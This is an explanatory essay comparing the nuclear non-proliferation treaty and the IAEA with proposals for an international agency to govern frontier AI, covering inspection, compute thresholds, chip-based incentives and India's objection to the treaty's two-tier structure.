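# Nuclear Non-Proliferation as a Model for Governing AI: What the IAEA Can Inspect, Afford and Enforce

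## The treaty, the agency and the idea of copying them for AI

The nuclear non-proliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspections and penalties that governments use to try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. Its core is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Since 2023, company heads, UN officials and researchers have proposed a similar international body for artificial intelligence, usually called "an IAEA for AI". Some proponents want an office that writes technical standards, while others want a treaty that puts inspectors in data centres.

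### Why the material is the hard part of a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when they absorb a neutron, releasing energy and more neutrons that split other atoms. In practice, this material is either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. If enough of either comes together fast enough, the chain reaction grows out of control in about a millionth of a second.

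The principles behind nuclear weapons have been public for decades, and the simplest design is not very demanding. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, were so confident in their uranium design that the United States used it on Hiroshima without a full test. Most of the project's money went into the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium.

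Uranium from the ground is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is slow because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by only about one percent. Modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges. The slightly lighter gas, which contains more uranium-235, collects nearer the centre, and operators pass it on through hundreds or thousands of machines. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapon designers prefer about 90 percent.

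Those enrichment levels are closer than they look, because most of the unwanted atoms are gone by the time uranium is fit for a power station. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 percent, the plant must remove 825 of the other 993, which leaves 175 atoms in all. At 20 percent, 35 atoms remain, and at 90 percent, about 8 remain. (This count is idealised, since real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way.) The same centrifuges, with their piping rearranged, can remove the rest of the unwanted atoms.

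Plutonium poses the same problem but is produced differently. It barely occurs in nature, but it forms inside any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel, because uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. To recover it, workers dissolve the spent fuel in acid and extract the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. The chemistry is easier than running centrifuges, but the fuel is so radioactive that workers have to do everything by remote control behind heavy shielding. Several countries have built civilian reprocessing plants to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel.

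An inspector therefore cannot tell a weapons programme from an energy programme by the type of plant, and has to check how much material went in, how much came out and where it is now. But anyone building a bomb needs a rare substance that takes large industrial equipment to produce. Advocates of an IAEA for AI hope to find something equally scarce and countable in the making of AI.

### The rules, the inspector and the Security Council

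Three institutions share the work of non-proliferation, and news reports often confuse them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no inspectors of its own. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, in exchange for promises about civilian technology and disarmament. Nearly all states belong, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

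The IAEA carries out the inspections, and its members include India, Pakistan and Israel, which are not parties to the treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five international security arrangements, puts the agency's membership at 178 states. A Board of Governors with 35 seats makes the main decisions. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The Board also chooses the Director General by a two-thirds majority, subject to the conference's approval. If the Board finds that a state has breached its inspection agreement (a non-compliance finding), it reports the state to the UN Security Council. Wasil and colleagues stress that the agency supplies information and has no authority to act against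 the state directly.

Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. It has fifteen seats, ten of which rotate among elected states. The five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The council can authorise force. It can also order trade restrictions, travel bans and asset freezes, which each government must then carry out under its own law.

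The agency was founded in 1957, eleven years before the treaty it verifies, and originally had a different purpose. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material to an international bank, from which an agency would supply peaceful projects. Eighty-one nations approved a statute in October 1956 and the agency came into being the following July, as a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies recounts in the school's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023). The bank never became important. But the statute also allowed the agency to apply safeguards, its term for accounting, inspection and monitoring, when the parties to another agreement asked for them. Through the 1960s its inspectors checked individual reactors and shipments, often because the supplying country had insisted.

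The NPT's negotiators chose an existing agency, the IAEA, to verify compliance. The treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, covering all nuclear material on its territory. The inspectors' legal rights come from these agreements rather than from the NPT itself, to which the agency is not a party. A relevant precedent for AI is that the inspectorate had already existed for eleven years, with modest powers and a few facilities to practise on, before governments agreed on the rules that made it important.

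Governments have already copied the IAEA's design once. Wasil and colleagues describe how it became the model for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces a 1997 ban and can send inspectors to any of its 193 member states. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors revealed it. Comparing five cases led Wasil and colleagues to call verification essential to any AI agreement. Five cases are few to generalise from, however, and AI may offer inspectors nothing comparable to the physical samples they can take of chemicals and uranium.

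### How a frontier model is trained and run

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how a program turns an input into an output. Developers start with random weights and have the program work through an enormous quantity of text, predicting each next token, or fragment of text. After each batch, an algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce them. After trillions of tokens, the program predicts well enough to write, translate and reason. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as coding problems, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts.

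The cost of this comes down mostly to arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts the first stage of training at six operations per weight per token:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would thus take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A specialised AI chip of the 2023 generation, at a realistic working rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need over 2,800 years. Ten thousand such chips, wired together to work as one machine, would need about three and a half months. This kind of computing power is called compute. Chips in the same data centres also run the finished model, which makes another pass through the weights for every token of every answer. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a service with hundreds of millions of users, or a company with thousands of AI agents working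 around the clock, also needs a great many chips.

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a data set, and engineers who know an algorithm take that knowledge with them when they leave. Compute, however, depends on chips, which are physical objects. A handful of firms design the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A data centre full of these chips is hard to hide because it can draw as much electricity as a city and needs cooling plant to match. Most proposals for inspecting AI therefore begin with chips and data centres, the closest equivalent AI has to the centrifuge halls used to enrich uranium.

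The comparison weakens once training ends. A thief can copy a file of weights onto portable drives and leave the original where it was, which is impossible with plutonium. RSIS also raises the concern that any ordinary-looking office could house a criminal use of AI. That is a fair point about the use of models, but it applies much less to inspecting the sites where companies build the most capable ones.

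### Where the proposal came from

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the comparison famous in May 2023. At a US Senate hearing, it called for an agency similar to the IAEA, The Decoder reported, and it expanded on the idea on 22 May in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). There, chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They proposed that any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely companies deployed their models and set security requirements.

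The three founders wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to work without licences or audits. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what a chatbot may say. They suggested that companies adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and that individual countries legislate, before any world body existed. They rejected stopping development altogether, partly because a halt would take "something like a global surveillance regime". Their own agency would need some of that reach, since it would have to find every project over the threshold, including undeclared ones. For this, they said, tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way".

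That month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that ranked the danger from AI alongside nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In June Altman cited the IAEA as a model while on a world tour, and shortly afterwards, according to RSIS, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed a similar watchdog for AI. The timeline of calls for regulation in UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* opens with a warning Guterres gave the General Assembly in 2017.

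Neither Altman nor Guterres has dropped the idea. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes Altman using almost the same words three years later, with a new emphasis on an agency that could "rapidly respond" to changing circumstances. On 23 November 2026 Guterres, a few weeks from the end of his term, asked a summit on AI safety in Barbados for a multilateral framework by the following year. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that he wanted independent and credible oversight to back it. An inspectorate would fit that description, but so would something much weaker.

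The idea also has recent sceptics. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because verification is technically almost impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the huge number of users, and the speed with which a dual-use technology spreads into other systems. The last two are strong objections, but they concern finished models already in circulation. Secrecy is the harder objection to inspecting training, because a government that treats its AI laboratories as military assets will not readily admit foreign inspectors.

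### What people mean by an "IAEA for AI"

Proposals to copy "the IAEA" for AI are confusing partly because the agency does several jobs. It publishes safety standards, runs an inspectorate and owns a reserve of reactor fuel, and a proposal can mean any of these. It can also mean the rules against proliferation, which are in a separate treaty.

The most modest version of the idea is a standards body. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international organisation that would set containment standards for AI models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they considered voluntary industry commitments inadequate and wanted governments to work towards formal oversight. The standards and registry would still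 be useful without formal oversight, and would require much less of national governments than opening their data centres to inspectors.

OpenAI's founders had an inspectorate in mind, which is the version of the idea closest to what the IAEA is known for. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) takes 24 of the agency's methods and assesses how far each could apply to AI.

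Other proposals start from the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs, measured in computing operations, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Because the parties would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and verify what the chips were doing. The inspectors OpenAI has proposed would look at much the same hardware, but their purpose would be to let development continue safely rather than to confirm that it had stopped.

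The fourth version is a supplier modeled on the IAEA's fuel bank, a later and much smaller form of Eisenhower's idea. Since 2019 the agency has kept a stock of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country that loses its commercial supply through no fault of its own can buy from the stock, so it has less reason to build an enrichment plant. An AI agency might similarly offer computing time or access to advanced models to countries that accept its rules. Wasil and colleagues found that existing agreements use shared benefits of this kind to attract members. But reactor fuel cannot be used directly in a bomb, whereas any AI model worth having may be capable enough to misuse. The agency would probably have to keep the model's weights on its own servers and sell only the use of them.

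None of these versions settles what happens when a state refuses. Miles Brundage, whom the OpenAI founders thanked for his help with their 2023 post, later took up the problem in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He argues that an IAEA for AI would not by itself settle how to deal with a country that refuses to follow the rules. He adds that it would help little if governments could agree only on rules against the worst risks and the danger came from something else.

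## What the treaty exchanges, and whether it slowed the spread of weapons

An inspectorate needs countries to have a reason to accept its rules. Under the NPT, non-nuclear states accepted inspection as their half of an exchange. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out the whole exchange in eleven short articles.

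### Who promises what

In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or obtain them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to accept such weapons, build them or seek help in building them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot avoid them by saying its device is for peaceful work such as digging canals. Neither article mentions enriching uranium or separating plutonium, so a member is free to come quite close to a weapon.

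Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards. Each must start negotiating its agreement with the agency by the day it joins, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months. The article doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but no party may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment designed to process it, unless safeguards cover the material. Inspectors must also avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development.

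In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, provided that a state complies with the first two articles. All parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with particular regard to developing countries. The article sets no quantities, prices or dates, so no member can use it to claim a specific reactor.

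Article VI commits every party, with or without nuclear weapons, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament. It sets no deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm, although non-nuclear states must admit inspectors within eighteen months. Many governments objected to this at the time, and the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* reports that Argentina called the result "the disarmament of the disarmed".

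*The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (Horovitz and Schneider, 2026), an analysis for the German research institute SWP, separates the treaty's strategic core from the promises on energy and disarmament that negotiators added later. At the core, each state gives up the bomb because it expects its neighbours to do the same. The later promises dominate the speeches at conferences. On this reading, the most valuable thing a member receives is the restraint of other members, and the nuclear powers give up nothing to provide it.

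### Joining, staying and leaving

The treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 closed the list of nuclear-weapon states. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would take a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The parties have never amended the treaty. If governments wrote a compute threshold into the main text of an AI treaty under a similar rule, they would probably be stuck with it long after better algorithms had made it meaningless.

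Leaving the treaty is much easier. Under Article X, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and explain what those events are. The article sets no penalty and does not oblige the state to return technology it acquired as a member, although a supplier can require this by contract. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

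The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a conference was to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or for good. On 11 May 1995, in New York, the parties chose to extend it indefinitely. They also agreed on a stronger review process and disarmament principles, and called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The non-nuclear states gave up a good deal of leverage, since the nuclear powers no longer had to worry that the treaty might lapse.

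The treaty's members hold a review conference, normally every five years, which works by consensus. The last three conferences failed to agree on a final document. Horovitz and Schneider report that the immediate cause in 2026 was a dispute between the United States, which wanted a passage on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran, which refused to be singled out. Delegations still stressed in their closing statements how much they valued the treaty.

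The treaty has 191 parties, counting North Korea. The only UN members that never joined are India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. The first three have nuclear weapons but accept some inspections. According to the Fiker Institute's *Nuclear Non Proliferation* (2025), they operate under an older system, item-specific safeguards, which covers only the facilities or materials that a state and the agency have agreed on.

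### The forecasts and the outcome

The case for the treaty usually starts with how far people expected nuclear weapons to spread. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, observed that every country able to build atomic weapons had so far done so. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he saw the possibility of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations in the 1970s. Four countries had the bomb when he spoke. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, the first half of a two-part review of the evidence by the Washington think tank, lists five more that have it today: China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

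Kennedy was drawing on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, describes the study in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. McNamara named eight states that might acquire weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He expected many more to follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five.

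McNamara's list was more accurate than its reputation suggests. China tested in 1964, Israel had a bomb by 1967, and India tested in 1974, a year later than predicted. South Africa later built six weapons and then dismantled them. Sweden never built any, and neither did Australia, Japan or Germany, all American allies. McNamara missed Pakistan and North Korea, but his larger mistake was expecting many more countries to follow. The CIA made a similar mistake after India's test, when it listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear weapons.

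Nine nuclear powers is a much better result than the 25 Kennedy warned of, but the treaty does not explain the whole difference. It was one of several ways governments acted against that danger, and six of today's nine nuclear powers had their weapons before the NPT opened for signature. Of the four states that built their first bomb later, India, Pakistan and South Africa were outside the treaty at the time. North Korea had been a member, and first tested in 2006, three years after it announced that it was leaving.

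No country has produced a nuclear weapon while it was under the treaty and its safeguards, but Iraq came close before the war over Kuwait stopped it. CSIS notes that in 1991 coalition forces found a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium there, and that experts later thought Iraq might have been less than a year from a test.

### Why so few states built the bomb

Superpower pressure is the main alternative to the treaty as an explanation for the limited spread of nuclear weapons. China's test in 1964 surprised Washington and Moscow and pushed them into working together. The United States promised to protect allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled the regime as collusion between the two superpowers.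 CSIS objects that such an arrangement should have weakened when the Cold War ended, but France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty around then or later. American power can explain some of these decisions too. *Durable Institution Under Fire*, an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, links the treaty's success first to the two-bloc world and then to the period of American dominance.

Recent events fit the security-guarantee explanation fairly well. Horovitz and Schneider find that the countries now debating a bomb are mainly American allies that feel threatened by Russia or China and have begun to doubt Washington. Politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany have raised the question, and so have South Koreans. These allies have lost confidence in American protection, while their obligations under the NPT are the same as they were ten years ago. Other states complain more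 loudly about the treaty's unfairness. No ally is yet known to have decided to build a weapon.

Export controls are harder to treat as a separate cause, because they put Article III's rule on exports into practice. After India's test, the main suppliers formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and drew up a list of items they would sell only under safeguards. The controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan still ran a sophisticated smuggling network, and North Korea showed that a poor country could build a bomb with enough determination.

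Robichaud attributes the limited spread of nuclear weapons mainly to states' own choices. About two dozen countries keep some technical ability to build a weapon as a hedge, and the great majority of states weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against one. He thinks that sanctions and the threat of force increased the disadvantages, that alliances reduced the advantages, and that a norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any of them. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a 1967 treaty that keeps the region free of nuclear weapons.

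Whether a government wants a bomb depends partly on whether it thinks its neighbour is building one, and inspections help reassure it. A country's lack of interest in nuclear weapons is therefore not necessarily a reason to discount the NPT, although the political scientist Richard Betts has argued that the treaty is an effect of non-proliferation and not a cause of it. Inspections also give other governments evidence to act on. The outside world knew little about Iran's programme until IAEA reports began describing it in 2003. CSIS concludes that the treaty has at least made proliferation harder to do and easier to stop. That seems right, but it does not establish how many more countries would have nuclear weapons without the treaty.

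### Measuring the treaty's effect

Comparing members with non-members is a misleading way to measure the treaty's effect because governments chose whether to join. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want the bomb and that the treaty doesn't change what any state wants. If 76 of the 80 states that don't want the bomb sign, along with 4 of the 20 that do, then 5 percent of members and 80 percent of non-members will be seeking one. The treaty would appear to have a large effect even though it had none.

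The second part of the review, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains that members differ in why they joined and stayed. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others did, but gave in to pressure from allies or accepted offers of technology. In a few, later leaders may have regretted joining but stayed because leaving would have attracted attention. Researchers cannot tell these groups apart in the data, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. This may be why earlier studies disagreed. Of 13 that looked for a link between membership and proliferation, 6 found that members were less likely to pursue or acquire weapons, and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

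Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around the problem in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* Treating each state in each year as a separate case, they estimated how likely the state was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances. They then paired members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a state pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

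Matching can only adjust for factors that researchers can observe, and they can't observe a leader's private wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result, though a weaker one could still reduce the estimated effect. Nuclear programmes are also secret, so their start and end dates are partly guesswork, and there are so few of them that recoding a handful can change a finding. Almost every state has now joined the treaty, so the comparison rests mainly on its early decades. Because of these problems, the size of the effect is less well supported than its direction.

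To isolate the treaty's effect on the spread of weapons, researchers would need governments to have joined at random, or a second history without the treaty. CSIS suggests that statistics may never settle the question. For anyone designing an AI agreement, the evidence supports a treaty as a useful part of a larger arrangement. In the nuclear case, powerful states also offered protection, controlled exports and threatened penalties.

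### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the fullest attempt to adapt the treaty's bargain to AI, and its title echoes Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. It proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a club. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting these efforts. The club's leverage would come from hardware, since the United States and its allies account for more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

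| | NPT | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|
| What the leading states give | Civilian nuclear cooperation and a promise to negotiate disarmament | Regulation of their own frontier developers, plus subsidised AI services, computing capacity, training or cash |
| What other members give | No nuclear weapons, and safeguards on all nuclear material | The same safety standards for any frontier AI, with monitoring of large computing providers |
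| What outsiders lose | Nuclear supplies without safeguards | Advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | Inspectors from a central body, other members and, informally, national intelligence services |

The leading states would give up more here than the nuclear powers did, because they would have to hold their own companies to the common standard, whereas the NPT lets the five nuclear powers keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament. O'Keefe admits that this works best if private firms do most of the frontier development. A government that builds advanced AI for its own military would have to regulate itself, and one that depends on a national champion may be tempted to regulate it leniently.

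The safety rules would place almost no burden on a country with no frontier developers, because they would apply to nobody there. Its concession would be to let others monitor its large data centres and to give up the option of building unregulated systems later. In exchange, it could choose among benefits that include chips reserved for running models and help in adapting those models to local needs. O'Keefe wants the recipients to take the lead in saying what would attract them, partly because some in the Global South feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promise.

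Other proposals make access to different goods conditional. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring states without certified regulation from importing chips. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), set out two ways to share AI with poorer countries. One follows the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund, which help pay for medicines and leave much of the planning to the recipients. Under the other, based on Article IV, countries would get models, compute and finance if they met safety standards and refrained from certain kinds of development and use. Klein and Patrick expect the eventual arrangement to fall between the two, with lighter safeguards than the nuclear ones, because the path to a catastrophic weapon is clearer from a reactor than from AI.

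All these proposals lack an agreed definition of what countries must not do. Article II forbids nuclear explosives, and everyone knows roughly what those are, but Robichaud observes that experts do not yet agree on which AI activities are unsafe. Until they do, a country that signs an AI treaty is promising to refrain from something that others will define later, so it has good reason to ask for a lot in return.

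### What the offer is worth

In the 1960s, nuclear power seemed to be the energy source of the future, so the treaty's promise of access to it was valuable. But only about thirty countries run power reactors today, and members without them have mainly received help with things like radiotherapy and crop research. They stayed in the treaty anyway, which supports Horovitz and Schneider's view that technology was never the main attraction.

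AI should be a better inducement than nuclear power. A country can use it without a decade of construction, and Klein and Patrick see uses in schools, clinics, farming and early storm warnings. But much of it is already on sale, which weakens it as a bargaining chip. Anyone with an internet connection and a bank card can buy access to a very capable model without signing a treaty, whereas a reactor has always needed government approval. An agency would have to offer something the market does not, such as a guaranteed supply of chips, or computing capacity that a foreign company could not switch off.

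Chips are scarce enough for that, and the United States has already tried rationing them. A rule due to take effect in May 2025 sorted every country into three groups, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes such as China and Russia got nothing, and most of the world fell in the middle. By then the Trump administration was planning to replace the rule with something simpler. Access to American technology is still a strong incentive. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).

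A second supplier could undermine the offer. Klein and Patrick argue that the nuclear bargain held because the superpowers agreed to limit supply and buyers had no other source, whereas strict Western conditions on AI could drive countries to China. But the superpowers did not control all nuclear supply. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, which was then outside the treaty. Suppliers had to work to close such gaps, and succeeded because the main exporters came to share an interest in doing so. O'Keefe accepts that if China succeeds in building its own chip industry, his club will be seriously weakened unless it lets China in.

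By sharing reactors and training, Atoms for Peace also brought more countries within reach of a bomb. O'Keefe worries that a state could join an AI agreement, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. Chips become obsolete within a few years, so a supplier keeps some leverage over the buyer, much as a seller of reactor fuel does, but a state can keep copied weights indefinitely. A withdrawal clause like the NPT's, which requires three months' notice, would increase the risk because a large training run takes about that long.

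Article V of the NPT is a precedent for sharing a technology's benefits without handing over the technology. In 1968 some engineers still hoped to use nuclear explosions for mining and excavation, and the article promised non-nuclear states the benefits at the lowest possible charge. Because Article I forbids transferring the devices, the nuclear powers would have had to keep control of them and provide the explosions as a service. No state ever took up the offer, but selling the use of an AI model while keeping its weights would follow the same pattern. Customers would then depend on the supplier's goodwill, and many governments want to escape that dependence.

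Besides access to technology, a country that renounced the bomb received its neighbours' restraint in return. An AI treaty would differ most in this part of the bargain. Few countries today have a neighbour that could build a frontier model, so a promise of restraint from other small states is worth little to them. The restraint that would matter is that of the United States and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports one argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread. Washington and Moscow had reached that point by the mid-1960s. By the same argument, a multilateral deal on AI is unlikely until the leading powers agree on what a stable balance between them would look like.

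## The charge of nuclear apartheid

Under the NPT, most states renounce a weapon that five others may keep. India objected to this before the treaty existed, and its diplomats have compared the arrangement to apartheid. An AI agreement that let some countries build systems that others may not would face the same accusation.

### India's objection, in public and in private

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft of the treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. India's delegate, V.C. Trivedi, replied on 28 September in a speech printed in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). He argued that the draft stopped new countries from making nuclear weapons while giving the existing nuclear powers a licence to make more. Its preamble expressed hopes for disarmament, but no article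 dealt with it, and Trivedi saw no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". The inspection article was still blank. Trivedi thought the powerful deserved more suspicion than "the weak, the unarmed and the unpossessed", and he wanted the article to cover every country.

Trivedi's own proposal was milder than his rhetoric, since it let the nuclear powers keep the weapons they had. Every party would promise to make no more, and inspectors would check every party's enrichment and separation plants. He conceded that this would freeze the danger without removing it. He wanted a disarmament programme in the treaty, but he knew the nuclear powers would refuse, so he asked for a separate article affirming their resolve to disarm. Romania, a Soviet ally, complained the same day that the draft would legalise the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear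 states.

The negotiators later added Article VI, which is close to what Trivedi had been willing to settle for, but they never added the general halt to production. India abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

The word "apartheid" came out of a narrower dispute over peaceful nuclear explosions. India wanted the right to carry out its own, while the United States proposed to provide them as a commercial service. *NPT@50*, an issue brief from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, traces the phrase "atomic apartheid" to speeches in 1967 and 1968 in which India's delegation rejected that proposal. The American view was that nobody can tell peaceful explosions from military ones, and India lent some support to it by calling its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion.

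Thirty years later, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, applied the phrase to the whole system. India had tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and Singh defended the tests in an American journal. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) argued that only Africa and southern Asia lived without the protection of somebody's nuclear weapons. He called these double standards "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" and asked, if deterrence worked in the West, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He also argued that the indefinite extension of the treaty in 1995 had made the inequality permanent and left India no option but to arm openly.

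Together, the two texts make three complaints: a fixed date divides states into two classes, the nuclear-armed states have not disarmed as Article VI requires, and inspectors mainly visit the states without nuclear weapons.

Indian officials were less indignant in private. In April 1968 the diplomat M.A. Husain advised his government on how to present its refusal to sign the treaty. In *NPT and Security Assurances*, Husain (1968) called the objection that the treaty let existing arsenals grow "purely tactical", because most countries understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons to new states. He recommended using the objection anyway. Nine days later the prime minister's secretary, P.N. Haksar, drafted orders for the delegation in New York. In *Instructions to India’s Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968) wrote that it was "safe to predict" that the coming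 proposals on disarmament would not go far enough. His draft instructed the delegation to vote for any stronger wording and then explain that it was still inadequate.

IDSA concludes that India had already decided, out of national interest, not to sign. But the indignation was at least partly sincere, because Haksar also complained in the same secret memo, which was not meant for foreign readers, that the treaty subjected states without nuclear weapons to inspection "while exempting the others". The argument could also be right even if India used it tactically.

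### The line drawn at 1967

A treaty that recognised every state with a bomb would have rewarded countries for building one, so the negotiators needed a cut-off date. The date they chose included China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010), a critical history, suggests that India's position probably hardened permanently once it became clear that the treaty would recognise China and not India.

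For decades suppliers refused to sell India nuclear technology, which slowed its power programme considerably. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that a buyer must have safeguards on all its nuclear material. India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to inspectors and kept its weapons. It still isn't a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, but it can now buy reactors and uranium on much the same terms as countries that renounced nuclear weapons. Weiss thinks the deal arguably destroyed part of the treaty's philosophical foundation.

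The exemption gave other countries a stronger complaint than India's. Indonesia has kept its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons since the 1970s, yet its access to nuclear trade is hardly better than that of India, which refused to sign the treaty and tested six devices. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and did not get it. The suppliers gave more weight to their strategic and commercial reasons for wanting India as a partner than to the treaty's cutoff date.

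### Whether the armed states have disarmed

The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow and decisions each took alone. That is a large reduction, but disarmament has stopped. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) notes that the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving them without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. No nuclear-armed states are negotiating new limits, and China is building up its forces. Kimball, who writes for the Arms Control Association, judges that none of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

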